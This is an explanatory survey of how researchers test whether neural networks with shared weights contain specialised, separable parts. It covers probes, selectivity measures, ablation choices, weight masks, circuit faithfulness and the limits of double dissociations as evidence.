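# Modularity and specialisation in neural networks that share weights across tasks

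## What would it mean for a network with shared weights to have specialised parts?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps, or layers. Each layer contains computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the neurons in the next layer. Since the layout of the layers stays fixed, the weights determine what the network computes. A small research network may have a few hundred thousand weights, while a large language model may have many billions.

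Training sets these weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples, measures its errors with a number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network performs the task, but its designers have no description of how. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers therefore have to find out after training whether a network has separate parts for separate jobs.

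### Training one network on several tasks

Engineers often train a single network on several tasks at once, hoping that what it learns for one will help with the others. In a simple case, described in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network to either add or multiply two two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Forty input neurons encode the four digits, ten per digit, two more indicate which operation to perform, and twenty output neurons encode the answer. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, so the layout doesn't determine where in the network each one should happen.

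Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a variant of the same problem. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The two tasks share all the network's weights except a final set of output weights for each, and training lowers the sum of the two losses. Xu's network has to produce both answers at once from the same input, with no instruction to add or to multiply, whereas the network of Csordás and colleagues could in principle switch off half of itself.

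Apart from Xu's output weights, these networks have shared weights, meaning that every task can use all the learned parameters. Training on an addition example can therefore change weights that multiplication also uses. Xu compared the weight changes that would help addition with those that would help multiplication, using a score on which 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite directions. With strong weight decay, a constant pull on all weights towards zero, the score lay between 0.24 and 0.38. With weight decay half as strong, it lay between −0.17 and 0.18, so progress on one task did little for the other and sometimes harmed it, an effect called interference.

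One reason to care whether a network has specialised parts is that training on one task can interfere with another. Csordás and colleagues point out that if addition and multiplication depend on different weights, further training on one does not affect the other. Sharing weights also has an advantage, because a component that serves several purposes learns from all the relevant data, so neither arrangement is better in general.

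### Networks with built-in divisions

A designer can also divide the network into modules from the start. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes such a model as f(x) = g(r(x)). The routing function r, which a network with shared weights lacks, determines which modules run on the input x, and the aggregation function g combines their outputs.

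The best-known design of this kind in language modelling is the mixture of experts. Certain layers of the model have many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) has 128 experts in each such layer and activates eight per token.

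Most of the evidence suggests that individual experts don't specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry. Wang and colleagues found that experts in a standard model specialise in surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and when they kept only an eighth, it fell by about 15. They reduced these losses to about 1 and 3 points by changing the training so that all tokens in a document had to draw on a common pool of experts.

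*RouterInterp* (2026) frames the dispute as whether an expert covers one coherent domain or a scattered collection of very small ones. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to text of a given kind, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind of text gave sets that overlapped by 58 to 74%, against 15 to 24% for different kinds and about 6% by chance. But the neurons for one domain lay in experts that also served other domains. The division into experts did not match the division by function, so even when engineers build a network with separate parts, researchers have to examine those parts to find out what they do.

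### Connections, functions and separability

Discussions of modularity often run together three properties that a network can have independently of one another.

A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. The usual measure, Q, compares this clustering with the level expected in a random network.

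A part is functionally specialised if it contributes much more to one task than to others. A neuron's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one domain than to others. Selectivity alone does not establish that the network uses the neuron, because a neuron can respond strongly during multiplication without contributing to the answer. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, borrow two neuroscientists' comparison to a speedometer, which tracks a car's speed but gives little information about what moves the car.

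Two functions are separable if damage can impair either one while largely sparing the other. The standard evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs only the first function and damage in another place impairs only the second. A module is a part that is both specialised and separable in this way.

Béna and Goodman showed that a network can have very modular wiring without strongly specialised parts. They built a network from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own image of a handwritten digit. Each group had to recognise its digit, but also needed information from the other group about whether the two digits were both odd or both even. They then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that existed. For this design Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)], which runs from 0 when the groups are fully connected to 0.5 when they are disconnected.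 A Q above 0.4, which counts as very modular, means that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist. Even at that level the groups specialised only weakly, and strong specialisation appeared only as Q came close to its maximum. Modular wiring is therefore poor evidence of specialised function, even in a network whose task divides neatly in two.

A network can have a specialised part without its functions being fully separable. Multiplying two numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the arithmetic network could in principle use a single adder for both operations, and machinery that converts numbers to logarithms and back. The conversion machinery would be specialised for multiplication, and removing it would leave addition intact. But multiplication would also depend on the adder, so there would be no way to disable addition without disabling multiplication.

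Vocabulary varies across this field, which makes papers hard to compare. For example, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity from what it calls separability, but its separability scores measure how much more each group of neurons connects to, or correlates with, one output than the other. These scores don't involve damaging the network, and are closer to a measure of selectivity.

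### Four kinds of part

So far "part" has been vague. Researchers look for specialised parts of four kinds:

- a set of weights, such as those without which the network can no longer multiply
- a set of neurons
- a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the joint activity of many neurons, which need not line up with any single neuron
- a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task

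One kind of part can be specialised while another is shared, as with weights and neurons. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, which carry signals, while the weights do the computing. In the arithmetic network, the output neuron for a final digit of 7 becomes active whether the 7 came from a sum or a product. The two operations share that neuron, but they may reach it through entirely different weights, from different neurons in the layer before. If a neuron serves only addition, however, the weights leading into it also serve only addition.

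A network can also have fully separate subspaces for two tasks without having any specialised neurons. Suppose a network stores a quantity a for addition and a quantity b for multiplication in two neurons, with activations a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both tasks, and removing either one damages both tasks. But the sum of the two activations depends only on a, and their difference only on b, so erasing the direction that carries the sum removes a and leaves b intact.

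Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, set out three tests for specialised parts. The strictest requires different functions to occupy different neurons. The next requires them to occupy separate subspaces that a rotation can align with the neurons. The loosest also allows the transformation to stretch and skew the space, within limits. A network that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones, but one that fails the neuron test may still pass the subspace tests.

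Barez and colleagues trace the idea of circuits to a research programme set out by Olah and colleagues in 2020, which treated networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Circuits raise a different difficulty because they can overlap. A circuit for addition and a circuit for multiplication might use the same neurons to read digits and different neurons afterwards, so whether they are "the same circuit" has no single answer. A network may also contain more than one circuit that can do the same job, so removing one may change less than expected.

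The idea of superposition comes up whenever researchers find neurons with mixed responses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network representing more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions, so that some features must use overlapping directions. Reading off one feature then also picks up traces of those that overlap with it, which does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

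*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of a two-dimensional space with red at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 1), where any third colour has to overlap with at least one of them. Shi and colleagues stress that mixed neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. The two-neuron network above has two features in two dimensions with no overlap, yet its neurons respond to both features. Superposition concerns how features fit into a space, and it does not settle whether two functions can fail independently.

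### Fodor's stricter standard

Network research took the word "module" partly from the philosophy of mind, where it originally had a stricter meaning. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor listed nine marks of a mental module, and a system needed to have most of them to an appreciable degree. Two are especially relevant. A module is domain-specific, which means that it deals with a narrow class of inputs or questions. It is also informationally encapsulated, which means that while it works, it can use only its inputs and whatever it stores itself, not what the rest of the mind knows.

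The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) repeats, is the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, so the knowledge that they are equal does not seem to reach the system that makes them look unequal.

Fodor considered encapsulation more or less essential, but later writers relaxed the requirement. The philosopher Peter Carruthers let modules draw on some outside information, and the evolutionary psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban counted any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. The stricter picture is disputed even for the human brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the fusiform face area, once a favourite example of tissue devoted to a single job, is also active when people look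 at cars and birds.

Most work on artificial networks tests a weaker notion of modularity than Fodor's. Béna and Goodman include encapsulation among the properties a functional module should have, but Csordás and colleagues define a module as a set of weights responsible for a particular function, and Saha and colleagues define it by selective damage. A part that adds could satisfy both definitions and still take in information at every step from the part that multiplies. Papers that report modules in a neural network have usually shown that some function depends on a particular part, but seldom that the part works in isolation from the rest.

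### From full partition to complete sharing

At one extreme, the arithmetic network could amount to two separate networks, one for addition and one for multiplication, with the instruction determining which is used. At the other extreme, every weight that matters for addition would matter about as much for multiplication, so any damage that hurt one would also hurt the other. There are many possible cases in between, including the network with a common adder and separate logarithm machinery.

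Csordás and colleagues place networks on this range with two ratios. Both start from the number of weights that the two tasks share. The first ratio divides it by the number of weights that either task uses, and the second divides it by the number used by the task that uses fewer. Both ratios are 0 under full partition and 1 under complete sharing, but between these extremes they can differ a good deal. If addition used 1,000 weights and multiplication used those same 1,000 and 3,000 more, the first ratio would be 0.25 and the second would be 1. The first ratio alone would suggest that the tasks are mostly separate, although multiplication uses every weight that addition uses.

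Both ratios describe only weights. The same network could look almost completely shared when researchers count neurons and almost fully partitioned when they look at subspaces. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much overlap two tasks should have, so Csordás and colleagues rely as little as possible on the ratios alone and mostly look at what the network can no longer do once the weights are removed.

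## How do researchers test whether part of a network is specialised?

Csordás and colleagues judged a network mainly by which tasks it failed after they removed some of its weights. Researchers also use simpler tests, which leave the network intact, and more elaborate ones. Some tests show only that a part of the network contains information about a task. Others show that performance depends on that part, and a few show that the part can do the task without the rest of the network.

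### Reading information out with probes

A probe is a small separate model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. Probes are usually linear and compute g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations in one layer, W is a table of weights, b is an offset, and g converts the result into an output such as a probability for each subject. Researchers train W and b on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. If the probe can distinguish legal texts from medical ones, the layer contains information about the subject.

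A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples from image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a part's role.

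A probe can also score well because of what it learns itself, rather than what the network represents. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang proposed one such baseline, the control task, in 2019, and Belinkov reviews it in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Researchers give words random labels, which a probe can only memorise. If the probe scores 95% on the real property and 70% on the random labels, only the 25-point gap is evidence that the network represents the property. The probing literature calls this gap "selectivity", as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron.

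A probe can also score well by detecting a property that is correlated with the one being tested. In an experiment with synthetic text, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examined activations that did not contain the concept being tested. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task. Accuracy rose as the concept became more correlated with the main task, because the probe was detecting the main-task feature instead. Domain probes are especially prone to this problem because domains differ in vocabulary. A probe that distinguishes legal from medical texts may be detecting their different words, which would reveal nothing about legal or medical reasoning.

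A probe's results also depend on how it is fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes, which don't penalise large weights, predicted their target well along directions that the network did not use. It proposes penalising large weights, and choosing the size of the penalty by intervening on the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test. Probes are also limited as a test of specialisation, because a probe reads a whole layer and can succeed when the information is spread across all of it. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found that a probe could identify the academic subject of a question with more than 85% accuracy in language models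 where no neuron strongly preferred any subject.

### Measuring a neuron's selectivity

To establish that last point, Armstrong and colleagues needed a measure of preference. For each neuron they averaged the size of its activation, ignoring the sign, over many texts from each domain. Calling this average M, a neuron's share for domain d is

share(d) = M(d) / [M(1) + M(2) + … + M(K)]

where K is the number of domains. With four domains, a neuron that responds equally to all of them has a share of 0.25 for each. One with averages of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.7 for the first. The researchers counted a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share exceeded 0.60.

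The result depends on what the texts contain. In a pilot experiment with multiple-choice questions that included the answer options, activations at the end of the prompt grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by the content of the question. Armstrong and colleagues therefore used the questions without the options. They also excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, because removing those neurons harms performance in every domain.

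A share doesn't measure the absolute size of the response, so averages of 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 also give 0.7. It doesn't measure what happens to the signal afterwards either. Armstrong and colleagues cite a case in which one group identified language-specific neurons from their activity, but a later group intervened on those neurons and found almost no language-specific effect.

Selecting neurons by the raw difference in activation between two kinds of input can pick out neurons that aren't specialised. According to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. A researcher could easily mistake these neurons for a language system, because they tend to show large differences in almost any comparison and disturbing them damages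 the model in general.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether neurons that respond alike also have similar effects. They sorted the neurons of simple image classifiers into groups, using several measures of similarity. Some measures compared how two neurons responded to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activations, and others compared how changes in the two neurons affected the output or the loss. Measures of the same type usually produced similar groups, but the groups based on responses agreed little with those based on effects. Knowing which neurons respond to a task is therefore a poor guide to which neurons produce the answers.

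### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás and colleagues use weight masks to look for specialised parts of a network based on task performance. They train the network on all its tasks, freeze its weights, and then search for a small subset that can still do one task.

Each weight gets an adjustable number l, which sets the probability of keeping the weight at 1 / (1 + e^−l), starting at 0.9. At every training step, the procedure draws a 1 or a 0 for each weight, multiplies the weight by it, and runs the reduced network on examples of the chosen task. A draw of 1 or 0 has no slope for training to follow, so the procedure uses a smooth approximation of the draw to adjust l. It minimises the loss on the task plus α times the sum of all the l values. This penalty favours removing every weight, so only weights that help with the task are kept. The final mask keeps each weight whose probability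 exceeds one half. The mask must keep or remove each weight entirely, because rescaling weights might teach the network something new.

The mask shows that the kept weights are enough to do the task. To test whether they are also necessary, the researchers invert the mask, which removes those weights and keeps the rest. They tried this on networks trained to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. Only the last two digits of each sum count, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

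| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent | All other weights | 2% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All other weights | 20% | 94% |

The split is almost perfect in the recurrent network, which processes its input over repeated steps. The feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, keeps some ability to compute a + b without the weights in the mask.

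The inverted mask gives a clear result only when two tasks use entirely separate weights. If addition and multiplication shared an adder, the inverted addition mask would disable both. To avoid this problem in image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all the classes and another with one class left out. Weights that appear only in the first mask are needed only for the omitted class.

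Learned masks are also limited because the search optimises performance, so it could in principle find a subset of weights that solves the task in a way the intact network doesn't. Csordás and colleagues found that mask training was stable, but a stable search could still find such a subset every time.

### Removing a part without breaking everything else

Ablating neurons works similarly. The researcher chooses a set of neurons, overwrites their activations while the network runs, and measures the change in performance. The main decision is which values to replace the activations with. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines most of the options below.

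| Ablation | Replacement value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | May lie far outside the neuron's normal range |
| Mean | The average over many inputs | May be a value the neuron never takes |
| Noise | The value after adding random noise to the input's word vectors | Can also leave the normal range |
| Resample | The value on another input, drawn at random | Varies with the draw, so needs averaging |
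| Counterfactual, or patching | The value on a matched input with a different answer | Removes only what differs between the two inputs |
| Optimal | The constant that does least harm to performance | Requires a search for each part |

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's output with a value that is arbitrary to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 4 and 6, and its variation has no bearing on the task. Later neurons have weights suited to an input of around 5, so a sudden 0 is a large change that falls outside their usual input range. Performance may collapse even though the neuron contributed no information. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The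 same objection applies to weight masks, which set weights to zero, and Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent of patching for weights.

Averages only partly solve the problem. A neuron that outputs 0 half the time and 10 the other half has a mean of 5, which it never outputs in normal operation. Patching and resampling insert values that the network produced on a real input, so *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice. But mixing values from two inputs can still produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

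The information that patching removes depends on the other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference input is an addition problem, a neuron that indicates addition will have the same value on each of them, and the ablation will leave it unchanged.

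The choice of ablation method also affects how large the damage looks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared three methods in a model with 32 billion weights. They ablated the neurons most important for one language task and tested the model on other language tasks. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points with patching, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means. On tasks outside language, it fell by less than one point with every method. Patching does the most damage because it supplies evidence for a wrong answer, whereas the other methods mostly remove evidence for the right one. The same tasks suffered with all three methods, but the size of a drop can't be compared between studies that use different methods.

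### The damage matrix and its random baseline

Researchers ablate each task's part of the network in turn and test the network on all the tasks each time, which produces a damage matrix. They test all the tasks because a drop on one task alone can't show specialisation, since the ablation might have harmed every task.

Suppose a network scores 90% on both task A and task B, and a researcher has found a set of neurons for each task. Ablating set A lowers the scores to 50% on task A and 86% on task B. Ablating set B lowers them to 84% on task A and 55% on task B. Ablating a random set of the same size lowers each score by 3 points, so the researcher subtracts 3 points from every drop to get the net damage.

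| Ablated set | Raw drop, task A | Raw drop, task B | Net drop, task A | Net drop, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 40 | 4 | 37 | 1 |
| Set B | 6 | 35 | 3 | 32 |

The net drop averages 34.5 points on the diagonal, where each set is paired with its own task, and 2 points off it. Each set therefore matters much more for its own task than for the others.

The random baseline helps separate the damage from losing these particular neurons from the damage from losing that many neurons of any kind. If random sets had caused a 35-point drop on each task, set A's 40-point drop would be unremarkable. The baseline also corrects the off-diagonal figures. Set A's 4-point effect on task B is weak evidence of a shared contribution, because the random set causes a 3-point drop by itself.

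A single random set of neurons is an unreliable baseline. Armstrong and colleagues drew one per experiment, and in their smallest model, ablating it appeared to raise accuracy on 150 mathematics problems from 30.7% to 36.0%, which they attribute to sampling variation. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) compares each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and ranks the damage from ablating the real group against the damage from ablating each random one. Matching the layer matters because ablation may do more damage in some layers than in others. Armstrong and colleagues drew their random neurons from the whole network, although the neurons they selected for Spanish and Chinese were mostly in the final layers, so part of the net damage could be due to the selected neurons' position.

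Studies often summarise a damage matrix by dividing the diagonal average by the off-diagonal average, which gives about 17 in the example. The two averages are more informative than their ratio, which becomes unstable when the off-diagonal average is close to zero. For one model, Armstrong and colleagues found average increases in loss of 3.37 on the diagonal and 0.006 off it, a ratio above 500. With a slightly different random set, the off-diagonal average could have been several times larger or negative.

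### Estimating importance with attribution patching

Patching requires a separate run of the network for every neuron tested, and the models Han and colleagues studied have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each. Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect from one run on each of two inputs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to measure how each part of the network affects the loss.

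The inputs form a minimal pair, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", after which the correct verbs are "are" and "is". For each neuron, the score is

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on the original input, 0.5 on the alternative, and a gradient of 0.4 has a score of (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Patching in the alternative value should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the answer is sensitive to that activation.

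In attribution patching, a neuron with an activation of 3.0 on both inputs scores 0, whatever its gradient. The model might still be unable to do the task without that neuron. For example, the neuron might indicate that a verb comes next, which it would do equally for "keys" and "key". Attribution patching therefore finds neurons that carry the detail on which the two inputs differ, and can miss neurons that the task requires on every input. If the inputs are arithmetic problems that differ in one number, it will find neurons that handle that number, but it may find others if the problems differ in the operation.

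The score is also only a straight-line estimate. If a neuron feeds into another neuron that no longer responds to small changes, the gradient is zero, even though replacing the whole signal could change the answer. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by computing gradients at several points between the two inputs. They add that the scores are better for ranking components than for measuring their actual effects. Han and colleagues therefore use the scores only to select neurons, which they then test with real patching.

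### Overlap between parts

Once researchers have identified a set of neurons, weights or connections for each task, they can measure how much two sets overlap. The most common measure is intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, which divides the number of members the sets share by the number that are in at least one of them. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with 200 in common have an overlap of 200 / 1,800, or about 11%. Csordás and colleagues used this measure for weights.

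The measured overlap between tasks depends on how many neurons the researcher selects. When Han and colleagues took the top 0.05% of neurons for each task, tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.8% and tasks in different domains by 2.4%. With the top 5%, the figures were 14.1% and 10.2%. The larger sets include many weakly involved neurons that serve all kinds of task. Two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons would overlap by about 2.6%, and two that each contain 0.05% would overlap by about 0.025%. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than random sets would, even when only the top 0.05% are selected.

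Low overlap can also follow from how researchers choose the sets. Armstrong and colleagues selected 2% of the neurons for each domain by their shares. A neuron's shares across domains add up to 1, so one that ranks high for one domain will seldom rank high for another, whether or not the network has separate parts. Random sets of the same size would overlap by about 1%. The sets for different languages and code overlapped by at most 0.3%, but the sets for different academic subjects overlapped by at most 1.6% and did not produce clearly selective damage.

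### Circuits and cross-task faithfulness

In a transformer, each component receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a researcher can change what one component passes to another without changing what it passes to the rest. Hanna and colleagues score every connection with a version of attribution patching and keep the highest-scoring ones as the task's circuit. To test this circuit, they run the model on the original input but give every connection outside the circuit the value it would have had on an alternative input. Only the circuit then carries the information needed for the correct answer.

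They express the outcome as faithfulness:

F = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score is the model's performance when everything runs on the alternative input. If the full model scores 0.8, the corrupted model −0.2 and the circuit 0.65, F is 0.85 / 1.0, or 85%. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85% for each task. F can exceed 100%, which means the circuit leaves out connections that work against the correct answer.

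Cross-task faithfulness applies the same test with one task's circuit and another task's inputs. A researcher might take the circuit for matching verbs to their subjects and see how well it names capital cities. A value near 1 means the circuit contains nearly everything the second task needs, and a value near 0 means it does no better than the corrupted model.

Cross-task faithfulness can disagree with overlap, which counts every connection equally. Two circuits may share 90% of their connections, but if the remaining 10% includes one that is essential to the second task, the first circuit will fail at that task. Circuits may also share only a few connections that account for most of their performance. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the connections that matter more. It favours larger circuits, which tend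 to do better on other tasks, and the average circuit size in their study ranged from 0.71% to 3.00% of the model's connections.

The results also depend on the size of the units tested. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of connections, the circuits took up about a quarter of the model on average, because including a component includes everything it does. If two tasks use the same component through different connections, these circuits won't show the difference. None of these tests would detect that two tasks use different directions in the joint activity of the same neurons. Detecting that requires breaking the activity down into subspaces.

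### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a task if performance collapses when it is removed, and sufficient if performance survives when everything else is removed. The weight-mask method tests sufficiency with the mask and necessity with the inverted mask. Ordinary ablation tests only necessity, and faithfulness tests only sufficiency. Hanna and colleagues define circuits as both necessary and sufficient, but a high faithfulness score doesn't establish necessity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures necessity separately, by ablating the circuit's components.

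A study that shows only that certain neurons are necessary for a task may have found a small fraction of the neurons the task depends on. For example, removing 20 neurons can ruin an arithmetic calculation that depends on 2,000, so it would be wrong to call those 20 the network's arithmetic module.

A study that tests only whether a part is sufficient may overlook other routes to the same answer. In the feedforward network with two additions, the weights in the mask for a + b were enough to compute it, yet the remaining weights still got 20% of the answers right, compared with 1% for guessing. A part can also fail a necessity test even though it performs the task in the intact network, because other components may compensate once it is removed.

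A larger part is also more likely to be sufficient for a task, and the whole network always is. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless the study also reports how much of the network the part contains. Even with both necessity and sufficiency scores, researchers need to test other tasks to show specialisation, because the same weights could be necessary and sufficient for several tasks.

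## Does a double dissociation prove that two functions have separate parts?

Neuropsychologists used double dissociations to study the brain long before anyone removed neurons from an artificial network. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two people whose reading suffered after brain damage. KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that the brain has one route that applies spelling rules and another that looks up whole words, and that each patient lost a different route.

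Either patient alone would be weaker evidence. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare a single dissociation to a damaged knee that lets someone walk normally but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, an ablation that ruins multiplication and spares addition may have damaged machinery that both operations use but multiplication depends on more heavily. A second ablation that ruins addition and spares multiplication rules this out, because multiplication can't be both more and less fragile than addition.

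When both tasks are impaired to some degree, damage to a single shared resource can look like a double dissociation. Suppose patient 1 has lost a little of the resource and scores 80% on task A and 60% on task B, while patient 2 has lost a lot and scores 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but patient 1 outscores patient 2 on both. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To exclude it, each patient must also outscore the other on one of the tasks.

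Even a clean double dissociation is weak evidence of how much two functions share. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that long-term and short-term memory could dissociate even if they shared a very large array of modules and each had just one of its own.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

In 1995 David Plaut reported a double dissociation in a network that had no module for either function. He analysed a model of reading that he and Shallice had published two years earlier. It learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The model represented meanings with 98 features, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". Concrete words averaged 18.2 of these features and abstract words 4.7.

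Signals passed from the letters through ten intermediate neurons to the meaning neurons. The meaning neurons also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" neurons, which corrected errors in the meaning over several steps. For each lesion, Plaut and Shallice removed random connections at one place in the network. They made 50 lesions at each place and severity, and counted how many words the network still pronounced correctly.

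| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate neurons | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up neurons | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The scores cross in both directions, so the double dissociation isn't a resource artefact. Yet the network used the same connections for concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the clean-up loop helped more with concrete words because they had many features, while abstract words had few. Concrete words therefore depended less on the direct path from the letters.

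Bullinaria accepts the result and disputes only the vocabulary, since the two damaged places could be called modules. By the definitions used here, they are somewhat specialised, because each matters more for one kind of word, but they aren't separable, because damage to either also caused heavy losses on the other kind. The advantage for abstract words appeared only after severe damage to the clean-up loop. Moderate damage there affected both kinds about equally.

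According to Malharin and colleagues, Plaut also found that random damage at either place could produce either deficit, although the usual deficit differed between the two places. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network, which connected letters directly to meanings and meaning neurons to one another. They trained it ten times from different starting weights, made ten copies of each trained network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one type. Damage to the letter connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning neurons almost always hurt concrete words more.

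The exceptions among the letter lesions count as a double dissociation only if two individual cases are enough, as neuropsychologists have often assumed. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such cases are the extremes of a bell curve of lesion effects. If a researcher makes 100 random lesions in machinery that two functions share and reports the two with the most uneven effects, each may well harm a different function more. A difference between the average effects of damage in two places is much better evidence of specialisation.

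### Small networks and single crucial components

Bullinaria and Chater objected that very small networks exaggerate these effects. They trained one with 16 hidden neurons, which lie between input and output, to copy eight binary digits. For 32 of the 256 possible inputs, the exceptions, it had to flip the last three digits. Removing one hidden neuron caused errors on 0.9% of the ordinary inputs and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50% of the ordinary inputs and 25% of the exceptions. The researchers could not identify a function that either neuron performed on its own.

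Such effects arise because large signals in a small network often cancel. If an output neuron receives +9 from one neuron and −7 from another, the total is +2, and removing the first neuron changes it to −7. Which patterns fail then depends on what values the weights happen to have. With more hidden neurons, each contributes a smaller share, and Bullinaria reports that the apparent double dissociations then become single ones, in which the exceptions fail first. Avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task requires.

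Bullinaria later found an exception in a network with 100 hidden neurons. It learned 200 regular patterns and 20 irregular ones, and the irregular ones appeared about 30 times as often in training. Regularity and frequency both protect a pattern from damage, but at different rates. He compared removing neurons with removing connections, at carefully chosen severities, and obtained a full double dissociation in a network without separate parts. Plunkett and Bandelow, in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, also argue that a system can show double dissociations while sharing its resources across tasks. Inferring separate parts from a double dissociation is therefore safer in larger networks, but still not valid in general.

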